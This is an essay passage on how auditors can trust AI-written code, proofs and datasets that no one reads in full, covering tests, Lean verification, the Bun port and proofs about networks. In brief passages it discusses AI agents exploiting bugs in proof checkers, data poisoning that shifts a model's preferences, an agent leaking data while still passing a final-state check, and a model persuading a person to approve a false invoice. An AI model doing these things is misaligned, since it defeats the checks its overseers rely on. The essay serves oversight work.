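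Still, the proposal would measure something comment counts can't. It resembles the active design reviews of the 1980s, in which reviewers had to answer questions and defend what they wrote. It might also improve work that no auditor selects. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

### Code as a black box

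One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took the opposite view. This developer thought that nobody needs to look at the code, and AI can rewrite it whenever the requirements change, if people write or review the tests, take full responsibility for them and make sure they capture everything the program should do. Another developer in the study read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer's knowledge of the code when deciding how to connect it to the rest of the system.

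The first developer's position is less radical than it sounds, because programmers already run machine instructions they never read. They trust the compiler, the program that translates their source code into those instructions. But a widely used compiler has translated a vast number of programs, and its users have reported many of its faults. For a new program written by an AI, the only evidence that it works is its own tests. Bodkin and colleagues argue that automated checks can't replace human understanding until someone proves the checks adequate.

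Passing tests can be poor evidence even for a tiny program. Suppose someone fixes the subtraction in the session program but not the clash of units, then tests that a new session is valid and that an hour-old session has expired. The program passes both tests, even though it ends every session after thirty milliseconds. Testing a ten-second-old session would expose the fault. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover every possible case, so a person who relies on tests without reading the code has to be able to tell which cases are missing.

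## Checking a small statement instead of the whole artifact

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of code. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take about 85,000 hours, or more than 42 years of full-time work. One day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct.

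Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check, even if they distrust the person who suggested them. Alpöge's proof is a far longer answer of the same kind. It is written in Lean, a language that requires every step to follow by fixed rules from definitions, earlier results and axioms (statements accepted without proof). *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small program called the kernel checks each step. A computer therefore reads all 17 million lines, and people have to read only what it can't check.

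### What people read in the Riemann proof

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the kernel can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. Somebody therefore had to read the statement. It concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.

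A number theorist can compare the formal statement with a textbook in a minute. The definition of the zeta function and the definitions it uses take longer to check, but they all belong to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which experts check by hand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the formal statement long before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge and Claude did not choose the wording of what they had to prove.

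People also had to look at the axioms, because anyone can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in Lean by adding it as an axiom. The communities applied four tests from the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that had appeared eight days before the proof. Between them, the checks covered these risks:

| What could have gone wrong | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
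| The code proves something else under the same name | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| The proof assumes something extra | A list of its axioms contained only Lean's three standard ones |
| A checker has a bug | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |
| Code hidden in the files interferes with the checking | The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof |

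Dozens of people compiled the code themselves. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took a little over three.

Bugs in the checkers were a reasonable worry. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding software vulnerabilities and had found some in Lean's own kernel. An agent that can't prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead, though Breitner had never seen one try this without being asked to. Still, Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends the strictest checks for both.

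Con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under Breitner's supervision, so Claude contributed to the Riemann proof and to one of the programs that accepted it. In code review, an AI reviewer that shares the author's blind spots is a serious problem. It matters less here because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and other people's checkers separately accepted the Riemann proof. A false theorem would get through only if all these programs had bugs that let it pass.

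None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in some 380 hours. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirms that six checkers accept it. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for readers, but it depends on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Mathematicians will want much more than this, but an auditor who only has to say whether the theorem is true doesn't need to wait for them.

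### Errors in a proof that mathematicians had trusted for decades

In mathematics, a group describes a kind of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

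It also exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more substantial. The largest was in the published proof of the unbalanced group theorem, although the theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The proof dated from 1986 and relied on a claim that has a counterexample, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Axiom consulted experts on the classification and proved a new theorem to close the gap.

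We can't calculate the reviewers' effectiveness from this, because nobody knows how many errors authors and referees had already corrected. But the classification survived even though a central proof had been wrong for forty years, partly because later papers can rely on a theorem's statement without relying on its proof. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, makes a similar point about software, arguing that in theory, once the statement is right, all that matters about a proof is that it exists. Since the unbalanced group theorem was true, Axiom could replace its proof without affecting the results that depended on the theorem.

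The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check than the Riemann hypothesis in that its statement is much longer. Mathlib lacks definitions for most of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit into none of the infinite families on the list. The Xena Project counts about 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's statement, which would take 28 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. In mid-November, the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right.

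That evidence guards against some mistakes but not others. If Axiom's definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably omit a group that exists, making the statement false and impossible to prove. But if one entry on the list were defined so loosely that it included every finite simple group, the statement would be true and easy to prove, but worthless.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

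The Xena Project gives an example of a misstatement that is false. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version written with them is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement, but any attempt to prove it will fail. A slip that limited *n* to multiples of 3 would be more dangerous, because that statement is true and mathematicians proved it centuries ago. Lean would then accept a proof of something far weaker than Fermat's theorem.

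People can also misunderstand what a correct statement covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" might assume so. Authors can make the same mistake about their own work. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of the 26 Lean files behind that website's claims. Six checkers accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

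The session program, which should end a user's session after thirty seconds, shows how such a proof could reassure everyone. Suppose a programmer has fixed the subtraction on line 3 but not noticed the clash between seconds and milliseconds. A manager asks for proof that the timeout works, and the programmer proves this:

> For all times, `expired` is true exactly when `elapsed` is greater than `TIMEOUT`.

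The proof is correct and covers every possible pair of times. The manager records the timeout as proved, and reviewers move on to other code. Sessions still end after 30 milliseconds, because the statement uses the program's own `TIMEOUT` and repeats its mistake. A better statement would be that `expired` is true exactly when `now` is more than 30,000 milliseconds after `start`. The programmer would be unable to prove that, and would find the defect by looking into why.

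### What a million test assertions left open

For most software, nobody has written a complete statement of what it should do, so programmers rely on tests. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to port it to Rust in 11 days. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. Sumner described the port that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a post for Bun (2026), which Anthropic owns.

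The port added more than a million lines, too many for Sumner to review. AI reviewers read all the new code, but the main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite. Its tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On Linux, the suite's 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. According to Bun's account, all of them passed before Sumner merged the port. In a reply on the forum Hacker News, Sumner denied changing the tests to make them pass and said that most of the changes to test files were new tests.

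This is strong evidence that the port had not broken Bun's ordinary functions. It couldn't rule out differences in cases the tests didn't cover, and people later found 19. In one, a necessary instruction was inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes. Zig ran the instruction in every version of the program, but Rust removed it from the version meant for users, so only the developers' version worked. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

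Sumner fixed all 19. The port also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release, which shows how much a large test suite can miss. In an AI-assisted analysis, *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, michaellady (2026) points out that the tests were the only standard of correctness and that the process did not compare the old and new versions on other inputs. Anthropic's coding tool began using the port in June, according to Willison. But in a critical post, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) notes that Bun had not published a release containing the port by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge.

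A proof can cover the cases that tests leave out if someone can state the requirement. In a talk, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described how an AI rewrote the compression program zlib and proved that compressing any data under a gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original. One sentence covers more cases than anyone could test. (Even so, a program that left the data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.)

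Bun has no such sentence, because it has to do whatever its users depend on. The length of the proof may be a smaller obstacle. Langley recalls that the people who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, wrote over 20 lines of proof for each line of code. At that ratio, a proof for Bun would take about 11 million lines, fewer than Alpöge released.

### Final states and filter rules

An auditor can therefore trust an artifact that nobody has read if:

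1. people can state the requirement briefly, counting every definition it uses;
2. a simple program that they have good reason to trust can check it;
3. the statement means what the people relying on it think it means.

A finished agent run can sometimes meet these conditions without a proof, because there is only one final state to check. For example, the payments agent had to stop payments to every supplier whose contract had ended by 20 May 2026 and change nothing else. Without anyone reading the transcript, a short program could compare the payments before and after the run with the contract list and report that Harlow's payment should have continued.

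But if the programmer who wrote the check also read 04/07/2026 as 7 April, the agent's mistake would pass the check. "Nothing else has changed" also covers only what the software records. An agent that emailed the contract list to a stranger would still pass, because the payments would be correct. And if the task were to report on which suppliers are reliable, nobody could briefly describe a correct final state.

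A program can check that every document in a dataset meets some requirements, such as not containing a certain phrase. It can also check part of a document's history using fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. Sutherland published fingerprints of the exported Riemann proof so that others could confirm they had the same file. Someone collecting web pages could publish a fingerprint of each page on the day they saved it, and an auditor could later confirm that the dataset contains only those pages, unaltered. This would rule out later tampering, but not poison that was already on a page when it was saved.

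Auditors most want to know whether training on the data will make a model behave badly. This requirement concerns the trained model, and no filter can establish from the documents alone that it is met, as shown by the model that came to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers.

### Proofs about neural networks

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so people can prove theorems about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small networks that pick the largest number from a short list. Each theorem guaranteed that a network was right on at least a certain share of all possible lists.

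The simplest proof is to run the network on every list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. For example, if the network finds the largest number by giving larger numbers more attention, a program can calculate the worst that could happen when two numbers are close, which covers many lists at once.

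Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main difficulty was small, unexplained irregularities in the weights. These may mostly cancel out in practice, but unless a proof shows that they do, it has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is weak.

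Later that year, in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained.

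A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just twenty tokens, so a proof about it would have to cover nearly all of them through explanation. Circuit tracing explains part of one output on one prompt, using a simplified copy of the model. *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) warns that many verification tools share this weakness, because they can verify a model of a system but not the system itself.

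AI may make very long proofs about networks practical, as it has in mathematics. But a false statement can't be proved, and "this model never gives instructions for making a weapon" is probably false of any model that has learned how to make one, since some strange prompt is likely to elicit the instructions.

Auditors also need a statement worth proving. The largest number in a list can be defined exactly, but we have no adequate definition of an honest answer, good advice or a hidden loyalty. If an auditor defined a dishonest answer as one that a second model labels dishonest, the requirement would fit on one line, but somebody would also have to audit the second model's billions of weights, because they would be part of the definition.

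Limits on the software around a model are easier to specify. For example, "No payment leaves the account unless a person has approved the invoice" is a requirement for the payment program, and a proof that the program meets it would hold whatever the model wrote. The proof wouldn't prevent the model from persuading that person to approve a false invoice.
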